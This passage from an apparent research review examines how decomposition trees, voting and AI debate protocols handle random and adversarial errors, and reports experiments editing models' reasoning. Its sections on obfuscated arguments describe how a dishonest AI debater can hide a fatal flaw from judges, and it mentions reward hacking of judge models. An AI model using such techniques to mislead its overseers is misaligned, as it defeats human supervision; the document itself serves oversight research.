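Voting also works better when each response covers few steps. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single response. When each response covers many steps, few responses get every step right, and Meyerson and colleagues' formulas imply that the computation needed for reliable voting rises exponentially with the number of steps per response.

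### When the votes share a mistake

As with a simple majority, asking a question repeatedly helps only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. If voting stops once an answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins 23% of the time. If the required lead is ten, it wins less than 2% of the time. In a task with a million steps, one such step is enough to spoil the result.

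Even the puzzle showed signs of shared errors. In a test of 10,000 steps, two runs had no errors in common. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce. Discarding long or badly formatted responses reduced the number of these steps. Responses beyond about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones, so an unusually long response was a good sign that the model was confused.

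Kohli's panel of nine showed that different models can make the same mistakes. On the questions about Colombian law, a vote of fifteen models was still wrong 15.7% of the time. If a tree needed ten answers of that difficulty and the errors in the votes were independent, all ten would be right only 18% of the time.

More generally, let q be the share of steps on which the most common answer is wrong. With enough votes, the chance that N necessary steps are all right approaches (1−q)^N. This is the all-or-nothing formula with q in place of ε, so voting can make each step far more reliable without removing the exponential decline. (Paul Christiano's proposal of reliability amplification also combines repeated answers, with the aim of turning a system that usually behaves well into one that almost always does.)

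q falls only if the votes differ in ways that matter for the question. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt, which may help if a particular wording confuses the model. But if the hotel's website is out of date, neither rewording the prompt nor using another model that reads the same page will help, and someone has to ring the hotel.

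## Random errors and errors placed by an adversary

An out-of-date hotel website introduces a random error, but someone who wants the root answer to be wrong can choose which errors to make. The average effect of an error is then a poor guide to the damage. In the conference tree, if one cost error in five is large enough to matter, an error at a random node is fatal about 44% of the time. A saboteur who can bribe only one person would choose the person checking the hall, because an error there is more likely to be fatal.

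Redundancy makes the difference much larger. Take a tree with 81 leaves (bottom nodes) and four levels of majority votes above them. Each vote combines three answers, so 81 answers become 27, then 9, 3 and finally 1. Suppose that the right answer is yes at every node and that software counts the votes correctly. If each leaf is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority formula gives these error rates:

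| Stage | Chance that an answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| Leaf | 1 in 10 |
| After one vote | 1 in 36 |
| After two votes | 1 in 433 |
| After three votes | 1 in 63,000 |
| Root | 1 in 1.3 billion |

About eight leaves are wrong in an average run, and they almost never make the root wrong. An adversary who chooses which leaves are wrong can make the root wrong with 16. Two of the root's three inputs must be wrong, then two of the three inputs to each of those, and so on down the four levels, which takes 2⁴ leaves.

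An adversary could ruin the answer by corrupting any of about 14 million sets of 16 leaves, each a minimal cut set. But there are so many ways to pick 16 leaves out of 81 that 16 random errors would ruin it only once in 2.3 billion tries. As many as 65 wrong leaves can be harmless if the 16 correct ones are in the right places.

Adding levels gives more protection against random errors, but it also lets the adversary change the root answer by corrupting a smaller share of the leaves. With ten levels, 1,024 of the 59,049 leaves are enough, or 1.7% instead of 20%. Close votes also help the adversary, because a single wrong leaf can change the root answer if the true answers split two to one at every vote.

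If every leaf is necessary, a single error in any leaf is enough to make the tree fail, whether the error is random or placed by an adversary. But the adversary can choose an error that nobody will find.

### Rare failures and inputs that always cause failure

Random failures and deliberate attacks need different remedies even for a single AI agent, and Paul Christiano proposed one for each in 2016.

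Reliability amplification is meant for an agent that behaves well except for a small chance ε, on any input, of behaving like an adversary. Combining such agents to do a bigger task makes the result less reliable, as in the all-or-nothing model. To counter this, Christiano proposes using three agents for each decision. They discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and then each votes for all the proposals it approves of. The proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random.

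Two or more of the three agents are bad with probability of about 3ε², and then the group has probably lost. Exactly one is bad with probability of about 3ε. If the group adopts the bad agent's proposal in a fraction g of those cases, the overall failure rate is roughly

3εg + 3ε².

With ε at 1%, choosing a proposal at random (g = 1/3) leaves the failure rate at about 1%. If the good agents can usually spot the bad proposal, so that g is 10%, the rate falls to about 0.3%. If they can always spot it, the rate falls to 0.03%. So in the best case the failure rate falls from ε to a small multiple of ε², as with a simple majority vote.

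The conditions are harder to meet than for a vote on a yes-or-no question, because many actions may be acceptable and the good agents have to agree on one. In Christiano's example, each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents can't tell good answers from bad, no procedure can bring the failure rate below 1%. When a task takes several steps, the agents also need a shared plan, so that the others can continue if one fails. The agents must also have roughly equal abilities, because a malicious superintelligence could probably persuade two well-meaning humans to do almost anything.

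Whether repeating the process improves reliability also depends on the initial failure rate. Suppose combining agents multiplies the failure rate by ten, and deliberation then achieves the best case. An agent that starts at 0.1% rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%, so it becomes more reliable with each round. An agent that starts at 1% rises to 10% and falls only to 2.8%, so it becomes less reliable with each round.

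All this assumes that failure is unlikely on every input. If an agent always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, its average failure rate is still 1%, but its copies all fail on the same inputs, so deliberation among them doesn't help. An adversary who finds one of those inputs can make the agent fail every time.

Security amplification is Christiano's term for reducing this danger by making bad inputs harder to find. He suggested splitting up the input so that no agent sees all of it. For example, suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If separate agents each handle a word or two and pass on only abstract descriptions, an attacker can't simply send the phrase and has to manipulate the agents into producing it themselves. Christiano later added that this method can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

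### Arguments designed to hide a flaw

An adversary who designs the tree has a further advantage. In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. One debater supports its answer with subclaims, the other disputes one of them, and the debate continues on that subclaim until the judge can settle a point directly. The judge follows only one path through a tree that may be enormous, so an honest debater has to know which subclaim is false.

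*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who could reason well but were weak at physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for either side to find, so the honest debater often didn't know where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

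Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. An honest debater can therefore present a test result and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, and offers two subclaims:

- it has no prime factor smaller than X;
- it has no prime factor larger than X.

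The dishonest debater chooses X so that neither side knows which subclaim is more likely to be false. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but finding out which would require progress on factoring the number, which is extremely hard. If the honest debater picks one anyway, the dishonest debater can split it into smaller ranges, almost all of which contain no factor.

The dishonest debater can also copy the honest debater's objection by saying that the proof of the primality test must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it is wrong but can't say where. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and any step the judge checks in the dishonest one is almost certainly right too.

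Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. But they give a general method, which is easiest to follow in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and that nobody can settle. The debater then makes two subclaims, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one subclaim is false, and nobody knows which. It is the first if A is false, and the second if A is true, because F is false.

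Each subclaim can be split similarly, using a new unknown statement. Ten rounds produce 1,024 subclaims, exactly one of which is false. Someone who could somehow check 50 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of finding it.

Each of these subclaims has about a 0.1% chance of being false. If 1,024 independent steps each had that error rate, all of them would be right 37% of the time. Here the argument is wrong every time, because the dishonest debater always includes one error. A low error rate per step therefore gives little assurance that the argument is right if an adversary wrote the steps.

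The physics problems included ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. For every physics question they studied, Barnes and Christiano thought they could build a dishonest argument that looked like an honest one. In their examples, it was unclear at each early split which half contained the mistake, and the only obvious way to find it was to check every node.

Length and complexity didn't distinguish the dishonest arguments from the honest ones, which could be just as long. Two honest arguments had trees of about 30 nodes each when they were less than half written. The debaters' largest disagreement about a leaf was between 96% and nearly 100%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. By the all-or-nothing formula, even 99% per node would give the conclusion of a 60-node tree only about a 55% chance of being right.

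However, the evidence consists of examples, with no success rate. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

### Small enough to search or robust enough to survive

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can't be relied on to find flaws, an argument deserves trust only if looking in random places would reveal a flaw if the argument were wrong. This is possible if the argument is small enough to search, or robust enough that it is right unless it contains many flaws.

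If a single wrong step is fatal, a checker has to read 99% of the steps to have a 99% chance of finding it. If an argument fails only when at least a fifth of its steps are wrong, and it does fail, 21 random checks give a 99% chance of finding a wrong step, whether the argument has a hundred steps or a million. The 81-leaf tree is almost this robust, because an adversary has to corrupt 16 leaves, just under a fifth, to make it fail.

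This is a much more modest hope than the original one. The theory behind debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find any flaw, and it suggested that a judge could therefore supervise arguments far too large to write out. Without that assumption, checking an argument in which every step matters takes about as much work as writing it out, and a debate adds little. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions can't rest on arguments that are small or robust enough for debate to work. They suggest looking for kinds of argument where debaters can reliably find flaws, or for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without a step-by-step justification.

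They expect the same problem in iterated amplification, which has no opposing debater. A tree may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer reliably, and a supervisor can't always tell such a tree from a good one without examining all of it.

One early idea for exposing such trees was a test with a known answer. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), the honest debater multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of the dishonest debater whether the result has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently says no, it has claimed knowledge it doesn't have. The test problems must look just like the real ones, and for some problems in cryptography nobody knows how to make them. The dishonest debater could also answer "I don't know", which proves little unless the test problem and the real one are equally hard.

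### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the honest side to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is. A round works like this:

1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
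3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim, until a human can judge it directly.

The estimator's probabilities for the subclaims should together imply the probability it gave the claim above them. If they don't, the prover earns a reward for predicting the direction of the mismatch. In the last round, the human's judgement replaces the subclaims. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and later rounds count for more, so one late success can outweigh all the earlier losses.

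Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. If these chances were independent, the whole argument would have a 35% chance of being right, so the estimator gives the tenth subclaim a probability of zero if the first nine are true. To earn much, the prover has to point to a badly wrong estimate. But the subclaim it picks will probably be true, so the 90% estimate will probably be off by only ten points. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the estimate there will probably be off by only about one point.

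Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth, on average over many questions. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but not vastly more as long as each split has only a few subclaims. The proof builds the estimator with a procedure that uses the true answers. Nobody could run that procedure, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

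### Why only correct arguments need to be stable

An estimator that can win by expressing doubt might also defeat correct arguments. Suppose a claim is true because ten subclaims are all true. A dishonest estimator gives each subclaim a 93% chance, which implies a 48% chance for the main claim. The main estimate is off by 52 points, but each subclaim's estimate is off by only seven, so the honest prover has little to attack. In the next round, the estimator can justify each 93% with ten new subclaims at 99.3%, each off by less than one point.

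To prevent this, the correct argument must be stable. A split is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing every subclaim's probability by less than ε changes the main claim's probability by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1 and ε is the size of a change in probability, not an error rate. The main theorem uses ρ = 1/2, so if ε is ten percentage points, changes of less than ten points in the subclaims must move the main claim by less than five.

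A majority vote on three true subclaims passes this test. Lowering each subclaim's probability from 100% to 90% lowers the majority's chance of being right by 2.8 points. If all three subclaims have to hold, the same change lowers the chance by 27 points, so that split isn't stable. With majority votes, an estimator has to give each subclaim about a 49% chance to give a true claim a 48% chance. The error hardly shrinks from round to round, and the human judge will eventually expose it.

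A wrong argument can lose even if it is unstable. The prover still has to show that an estimate is wrong in a particular direction, and it can't do this reliably without knowing where the flaw is. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) therefore describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If a true answer has no stable argument, the honest prover may fail to win, but a dishonest prover doesn't gain from this.

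It is less clear how often stable arguments exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an argument stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. But the new argument has the same answer as the old one only if the evidence is independent, so safety depends on that independence. Three hotel listings copied from one website would look like three independent pieces of evidence, and the protocol cannot check whether they are. Someone has to establish independence by other means, and people may not be good at judging it.

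### Objections to the protocol

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest arguments that are long and need every step, and stability rules out both. In the RSA-2048 example, the protocol would stop the dishonest argument, but it might also fail to reward the proof that the primality test works, because that proof needs every step to be right too.

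Barnes pointed out that debaters who understand the mathematics could quickly tell whether a step in the proof was false, but couldn't tell which range contained a factor. A better protocol would use this knowledge and trust long arguments in which the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. Barnes also thought that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or that honest debaters might often find more stable arguments than the ones in the physics experiments.

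The guarantee also requires the two AI systems to know roughly the same things. If the prover is much stronger and knows where the flaw is, it can steer the debate in ways the estimator can't counter. Irving agreed in the comments and said the estimator should be a similar model with access to the prover's context or reasoning.

Another reader asked what would happen if the human judges had a systematic bias, such as finding cheerful claims more probable. Irving replied that this bias could make the answer wrong even if people examined every branch of the tree, so a method for examining fewer branches can't be expected to remove it. This is another case of the problem of bad inputs, in which the agent that reliably fails is a human.

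### Follow-up work in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. The prover splits a claim and states an answer to every subclaim. If the second AI system shows that the claim depends too delicately on those answers, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the second system picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues there.

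In their example, a claim is true if most of the relevant research papers are sound and support it. Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the prover is wrong about at least 17, and checking one of the 66 at random exposes an error about a quarter of the time. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, one mistake could change the answer, and a random check would find it only 2% of the time. The second system can reject that argument as too sensitive.

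The same reasoning works for the 81-leaf tree. Suppose the prover answers yes at every node, but the true root answer is no. At least two of the three answers below any wrong answer must also be wrong, so a random path down the tree ends at a wrong leaf with probability at least (2/3)⁴ = 16/81, or about 20%. Running the debate 21 times would catch the prover 99% of the time, and the human would judge only one leaf each time. If every leaf were necessary, the chance of reaching a wrong leaf could be as low as 1 in 81. Reaching 99% would then take 371 debates, which is more work than checking all 81 leaves.

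This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one holds only on average. The second system doesn't need to know which subclaims are false or how likely false ones are. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Doing better would require extra knowledge, for instance about how people reach their judgements. The result supports Barnes and Christiano's conclusion about small and robust arguments, at least within the model.

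The proof assumes that the human always judges leaves correctly, and this assumption matters more as trees get deeper. If the judge errs at random 10% of the time, an honest prover loses 10% of debates on the 81-leaf tree and a dishonest one loses at least 26%, so a few dozen debates would usually distinguish them. With ten levels of votes, the loss rates could be 10% and 11.4%, and distinguishing the provers would take thousands of debates.

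*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a method that does without a second debater. According to Li and colleagues, one version of the method also requires the result to hold even if a small share of the human judgements are wrong.

Experimental evidence is much scarcer. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play prover and estimator on questions about long texts, with larger models judging the final subclaims. Neither player learned much. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

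Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, and argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain it. Their results can't establish this, because an experiment with models that struggle to write relevant subclaims isn't a fair test of the protocol. They also didn't test obfuscation, since they used shallow trees and planted no hidden flaws.

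Other forms of debate have had better results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained models on maths problems using scores from a judge model. When they trained a single model this way, its scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem. However, learning to exploit a judge is different from building an argument whose flaw nobody can find, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists obfuscated arguments as an unresolved concern.

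## Changing a subanswer to measure its influence

When a person or model combines subanswers by judgement, no formula gives the transmission probability t, but anyone who can rerun the tree can measure it. The method reverses the but-for test. Instead of correcting an error to see whether the root answer improves, the experimenter puts an error into a run that went well:

1. Pick a node and replace its subanswer.
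2. Rerun every node above it and leave the rest of the tree alone.
3. Repeat this many times, counting how often the root answer differs from the original.
4. Rerun the same nodes equally often without the replacement, and count again.

The influence of the replacement is the difference between the two rates:

influence = P(root changes | subanswer replaced) − P(root changes | nothing replaced).

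Suppose the root answer changes in 61 of 100 reruns when we change the food cost to €25,000, and in 8 of 100 when we change nothing. The influence is 53 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 points.

Skipping step 4 would credit the replacement with changes that would have happened anyway. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model pass its answer to a second model that also had its own evidence. In a test on writing database queries, 17 of the second model's right answers turned wrong after it saw the message, compared with 2 when it had the same number of attempts but saw no message.

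An experiment that changes a subanswer still needs a control when the model always chooses its highest-scoring token. Identical reruns then don't vary, but rewording the subanswer without changing its meaning can still change what the model writes next. Such a rewording is therefore a better comparison than an exact rerun.

If the replacements resemble the errors that occur at a node in practice, the node's influence estimates the chance that an error there is fatal. Adding up these estimates for all nodes gives the effective node count. Most experiments so far have edited steps in one model's written reasoning instead of subanswers in a tree, so their figures are only a rough guide to t.

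### Plausible and absurd replacements

In the conference tree, changing the food cost from €12,000 to €13,000 doesn't affect the final answer, but changing it to €25,000 makes the answer no. Changing it to €12 million may also leave the final answer unaffected, because the person adding up the costs would question the figure. An experimenter could therefore conclude that food errors are harmless, fatal or recoverable, depending on the figure they chose.

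An absurd replacement can lengthen a model's reasoning even if the answer stays the same, so counting only changed answers would miss this effect. When von Recum and colleagues inserted errors or irrelevant text into models' reasoning, some models wrote more than three times as much before reaching an answer.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) systematically compared different edits. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several written steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In some edits, they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. In others, they asserted a wrong answer with great confidence, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, drew a misleading analogy or contradicted a fact.

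The size of a numerical error hardly mattered. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, adding 1 to a number led Gemma-2-9B, a small and now old model, to a wrong final answer 68% of the time, compared with 65% for doubling the number and adding 3. A small mistake can ruin an exact calculation as easily as a large one, though it is less likely to change whether a total fits within a budget.

The kind of edit mattered more. On the same arithmetic problems, false assertions in words led to wrong answers only 19% of the time, probably because the model could do the sum without them. On multiple-choice questions, confidently asserting a wrong answer succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 8.5% for contradicting a fact. So an estimate of t from one kind of edit may be several times too high or too low for another.

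The position of an edit also matters. Edits a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for edits three quarters of the way through. Von Recum and colleagues also found that early edits did more damage. A model has more opportunities to repair an early mistake, but more of its later reasoning builds on that mistake.

### Easy and hard questions

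Jia and Mu collected 21,238 continuations from Gemma and sorted them into three outcomes. In silent bypass, the model carries on as if the edit weren't there and gets the right answer. In self-correction, it notices the mistake and gets the right answer. In error propagation, the final answer is wrong. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). Jia and Mu also tested two other small models, one of which, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, had learned from a model trained to reason at length. These are the shares of edits that led to wrong answers:

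| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning matters more when a question is hard for the model. Gemma's error propagation rose as its accuracy without edits fell from 86.5% on GSM8K to 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and propagated more errors on each. DeepSeek-R1-Distill fits the pattern less well. It was also less accurate than Gemma on every set but propagated far fewer errors on two of them, which Jia and Mu attribute to its tendency to check its own work.

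The figure of 40.9% is probably too high. The software that extracted the final answers sometimes recorded a stray letter "A" as the model's choice, and so marked right answers as wrong. In a random sample of 25 continuations from BIG-Bench Hard, two human readers found that 24% had wrong answers, while the software marked 44% as wrong. For MMLU, the readers found wrong answers in 15% of 27 continuations. With samples this small, the gap between MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard is uncertain.

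The evidence for an effect of difficulty is better within arithmetic, where the software compared whole numbers and was unlikely to make this mistake. Changing a number or an operation led to wrong answers 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% on the hard arithmetic problems. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts, though the global facts figure is based on only 54 continuations.

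The division between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable. Another language model assigned most of these labels, and they changed with the wording of its instructions. Across four versions of the instructions, it labelled between 4% and 89% of the right answers as bypass. The human readers agreed with each other on most of these cases. But of 119 continuations originally labelled as self-correction, they judged 86 to be bypass, because the model that wrote them never reacted to the mistake.

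### Deleting and resampling

Deleting a subanswer tests what happens when information is missing, not what happens when it is wrong. The person adding up the costs will probably notice if the food figure is missing and ask for it, but they may not notice if it is €3,000 too high.

Deletion is simple and needs no access to a model's internals, so researchers have used it on stronger models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) deleted one sentence at a time from models' reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Deleting a sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1% of the time in classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and 8.8% of the time on GSM8K. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 14.8% and 4.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on GSM8K changed 53.7% of the time. Newer models are now more capable than all three.

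Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when deleting sentences rarely changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't improve accuracy. But single deletions may rarely change the answer even when the model uses its reasoning, because the reasoning repeats information. If one sentence works out that there are 10 apples and the next adds 40 to that 10, the 10 is still there after the first sentence is deleted.

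Their highest figure for the film reviews, 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini, may be an artefact. They also showed models one sentence of their reasoning at a time and checked whether that sentence was enough to recover the answer. For the reviews, o4-mini recovered it only 1.6% of the time, although guessing positive or negative would have been right about half the time. The most likely explanation is that the scoring software failed to read many of its answers, which would also make the deletions look more damaging than they were.

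Resampling has the node answer its question again, so the replacement is a subanswer the node could have given. If the hall node is wrong 5% of the time and every such error is fatal, resampling its subanswer makes the root wrong in about 5% of runs. Replacing the subanswer with "taken" makes the root wrong every time. Resampling therefore estimates the node's contribution to failure, roughly ε·t, while a deliberate wrong replacement estimates t alone.

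In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used a version of resampling that comes closer to measuring t. For each sentence in a model's reasoning, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place. From the second group, they used only the continuations whose new sentence had a different meaning. They measured the original sentence's importance by how much the frequencies of the final answers differed between the two groups.

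When Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue freely, sentences that set out a plan or expressed second thoughts mattered more than calculations. Calculations matter most under an older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. But if the model had already decided on a plan, it might have done the same calculation regardless of the sentences in between. The main results come from only 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model to ten maths problems it sometimes solved, though Bogdan and colleagues also applied their methods to other reasoning models.

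Editing subanswers can't reveal a mistake in a decomposition tree's plan, which is its choice of subquestions. If the organisers never ask whether the hall holds 60 people, every subanswer can be right even though the conference is impossible. An experimenter should therefore also resample the choice of subquestions.

### Changing several subanswers at once

Changing one subanswer at a time misses errors that are fatal only in combination, like those about hotels A and B. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important* reports the same difficulty with written reasoning. Editing a single step hardly ever had a meaningful effect, because models could recover the answer from other steps, so the researchers edited several together.

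Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The conference tree has 55 pairs of nodes, and a tree of 127 nodes has 8,001. A fault tree can narrow the search to pairs that could cause failure together, such as the two hotels. If the combining rule is unknown, the experimenter can begin with nodes that answer similar questions or use the same source.

### What else the parent can see

A parent that receives only the subanswers has to rely on them. If it also receives the original question, it can answer from memory, and if it has the evidence, it can work out the answer itself. A subanswer's influence depends on what else the parent receives, so an experimenter should test the parent with the same information it will have in use.

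Gong and colleagues varied this information directly. Their 750 questions covered database queries, reading comprehension and questions that require several facts. One model wrote an answer with its reasoning. A second model answered with or without seeing this message, and with or without high-quality evidence of its own, such as the passages that contained the answer.

When the second model had evidence, the messages barely helped on average, because they made about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. The five models used as the second model were right without the message in 2,667 cases, and seeing it made 297 of those answers (11.1%) wrong. For the worst combination of model and question set, the rate was 32%.

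The 11.1% figure understates the effect of a wrong message because it includes cases where the message was right. The first model was wrong on about 300 of the 750 questions, so at most 1,500 cases had a wrong message. At least 250 of the spoiled answers came from those cases, so a wrong message led to a right answer being changed to a wrong one in at least a sixth of them.

Gong and colleagues examined 82 spoiled answers and found that the second model had adopted the message's specific wrong answer in 77 of them. The second models in this group included GPT-5.4. In another 60 cases, the second models nearly always cited the correct evidence in their reasoning but still followed the message. Access to the evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that a parent will use it to repair a wrong subanswer.

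The effect of changing a subanswer depends on whether the experimenter also edits the reasoning behind it. Reversing a message's conclusion and adjusting its reasoning to match moved accuracy in the expected direction in all 11 combinations of model and question set. Changing only the answer line and one sentence had a clear effect in four of nine. Good reasoning can even make a message with a wrong answer useful. When Kimi K2.6 wrote the messages for one question set, its wrong messages lowered the second model's score by 22.8 points on questions the second model could solve alone, but raised it by 19.1 points on questions it couldn't. On most of the questions where the wrong messages helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning.

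The evidence on whether the source of a message matters is mixed. Gong and colleagues relabelled the messages as unverified tool output, or removed the label, and found no clear difference. But in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected a false result from a peer and adopted the same text when it came from a subordinate agent. The subordinate case is more worrying for a tree, because each node gets its subanswers from the nodes below it.

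An early experiment suggested that splitting up a question makes the final answer depend more on the written steps. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions with a model from the same base as Claude 1.3. They had the model insert a mistake into one step, regenerated the later steps and asked for the final answer again:

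| Method | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy without mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 9.6% | 86.0% |
| Subquestions answered in one context | 28.7% | 85.6% |
| Subquestions answered in isolation | 33.6% | 81.8% |

Even with isolated subquestions, two thirds of the answers didn't change. The model still saw the original question when it combined the subanswers, so it could rely on its training instead of the subanswers. The figures also include some chance variation, since the model's output was partly random.

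Isolation helped more clearly when the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy then fell by 21.3 points with ordinary reasoning but by 9.2 points with isolated subquestions, because the nodes that answered them did not receive the suggestion.

### Edits with a known correct outcome

A root answer that stays the same after a subanswer is altered is hard to interpret unless we know what the parent should do with the altered subanswer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate answers into a decision. One task was to grade a chemistry answer by marking each item on a checklist as true or false and counting the trues. In one example, a model marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of those items to false, the model correctly changed the grade to 6.

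They tested 12 open-weight models with long reasoning switched off. Besides grading, the tasks were to fact-check claims using yes-or-no subquestions, to check statements against a table and to predict the output of a short program from a record of its steps. Fact-checking is the closest to a decomposition tree. On that task, averaged over 11 of the models, the verdict agreed with the model's own checklist 72% of the time, and it agreed both before and after the checklist was edited 49% of the time. So about a third of the verdicts that matched the original checklist did not match the edited one. Including the largest model, Qwen3-235B, lowers the two averages to 70% and 46%.

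Whether a model could do without the intermediate answers seems to explain much of the variation between tasks. Models couldn't easily guess a chemistry grade without the checklist, and the strongest ones usually followed the edits. In the programming task, they could see the program and work out its output themselves. Qwen3-235B's agreement fell from 74% to 16% in that task, but only from 83% to 70% in grading. The measure counts the larger fall as poor performance, even though ignoring an edited record that contradicts the program is the way to get the program's true output.

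Overall, models followed edits that corrupted a correct checklist more often than edits that corrected a wrong one, although in fact-checking the two rates were nearly equal. This suggests that errors spread more easily than corrections, which would be bad for oversight. However, the researchers tested corrections only where a model had made a mistake, and those questions were probably harder, which may explain some of the difference.

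Stronger instructions didn't reliably help. Telling the models to treat the checklist as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" raised Qwen3-32B's agreement both before and after edits in fact-checking from 50% to 76%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 31% to 21%. Having the model pass its checklist to a program that applied the rule worked much better. In most cases, the gap between agreement before edits and agreement both before and after them fell below three percentage points.

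Somov and colleagues think this shows that models had mostly struggled to apply the rule, except in the programming task, where they suspect that stronger models were bypassing the record. But the program also prevents a model from substituting its own opinion of the claim, so the improvement is consistent with both explanations. Either way, if a tree uses a fixed rule, software should apply it.

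In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used invented facts so that models could not answer from memory. They gave two small Qwen3 models a list of relations between made-up words and asked them to follow a chain of two to six links. Changing any link implied one particular new answer, and they counted a change only when the model switched to that answer, which excluded random disruption. When they edited a step in the text, Qwen3-4B gave the implied answer 88.2% of the time.

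They also edited the model's internal activity without changing the text. They recorded the activity at a step in a run where that step had a different value, and inserted it at the same step of the original run. This produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they inserted it at a random position. The weaker Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer 54.8% of the time, and its rate dropped from 68% with two links to 30% with six.

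Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its written steps. The gap may partly arise because editing the model's internal state is a weaker intervention, since even altering its internal record of the original fact produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time. In a tree whose nodes exchange only text, the result for text edits is the relevant one, because an error can reach the parent only through text.

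### A robust rule or an ignored subanswer

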